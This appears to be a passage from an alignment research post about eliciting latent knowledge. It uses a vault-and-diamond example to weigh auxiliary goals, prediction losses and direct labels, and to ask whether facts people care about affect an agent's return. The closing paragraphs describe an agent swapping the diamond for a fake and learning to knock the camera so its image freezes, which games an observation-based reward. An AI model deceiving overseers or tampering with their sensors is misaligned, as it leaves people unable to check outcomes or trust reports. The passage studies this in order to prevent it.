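Additional goals have the advantage that the agent must use what it learns. Once it sometimes has to reach room A, the layout affects both its values and its route. But the new rewards have to depend on the fact in question. In the vault, suppose that people score every goal by looking at the camera, and that a fake never looks different from the diamond. Then for each goal g,

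$$r(\text{diamond},g) + \gamma V(\text{diamond},g) \;=\; r(\text{fake},g) + \gamma V(\text{fake},g),$$

and a thousand goals distinguish the two no better than one. A single goal that involved weighing the stone could do it.

Prediction losses don't require anyone to list the important facts in advance, but they do require a sensor that records some consequence of each fact, and a model trained on them can still miss small details. In the vault, representing tampering can reduce the loss if the tampering later shows up on camera, but representing a fake that never shows up anywhere does not.

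When people can name a variable and measure it, the most direct remedy is to train the agent to predict it. This raises the supervision rank if the new variable is independent of the existing targets. To produce the labels, someone has to open the vault and inspect the stone, at least in a sample of cases where the camera is misleading. If the labels come from people watching the video, the agent learns to predict what those people would say, as the human simulator does. The agent may also learn the variable only to make the prediction and ignore it when it acts.

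For a short list of measurable facts, the best choice seems to be direct targets combined with a few goals that make the agent act on those facts. Prediction losses are better suited to questions nobody has thought of yet. None of these methods makes the agent's reports honest. That still requires something like the direct translator.

### Do the facts people care about affect return anyway?

An optimist could reply that the agent will usually learn what overseers want to know, because facts that matter to people tend to have consequences that affect return. A delivery robot that breaks things loses reward when customers complain. The Reacher agents, whose goals concerned only position, still needed velocity to predict their return. An agent with many goals and a long horizon has reason to know many things that nobody directly rewarded it for knowing.

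The argument weakens when consequences are rare or distant. Suppose the agent keeps working after it reaches the exit. Walking through room B wakes somebody, who complains one time in a hundred, and the complaint costs the agent 1 when it arrives 50 steps later. With γ at 0.9, the expected cost at S is

$$0.01 \times 0.9^{50} \approx 0.00005,$$

which an error of 0.005 in the Q-values would swamp a hundred times over. With γ at 0.99 the cost is about 0.006, and the agent might learn to care which room it crosses. The person in room B minds being woken just as much either way.

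It also weakens when the reward depends on what people can observe. Overseers most need help with facts they can't check themselves, but for the same reason, those facts often can't affect the rewards they give. For example, a theft that no one ever notices doesn't lower the agent's reward.

An agent that plans to replace the diamond with a fake has to keep track of both, or the plan will go wrong. Hidden facts can therefore matter to return, because the deception depends on them. But an agent can also discover a deception by trial and error. If knocking the camera happened to freeze its picture of the diamond, and the reward depended on that picture, a model-free agent could learn to knock the camera without representing where the diamond was. Even an honest reporter attached to that agent couldn't say whether the diamond was gone.
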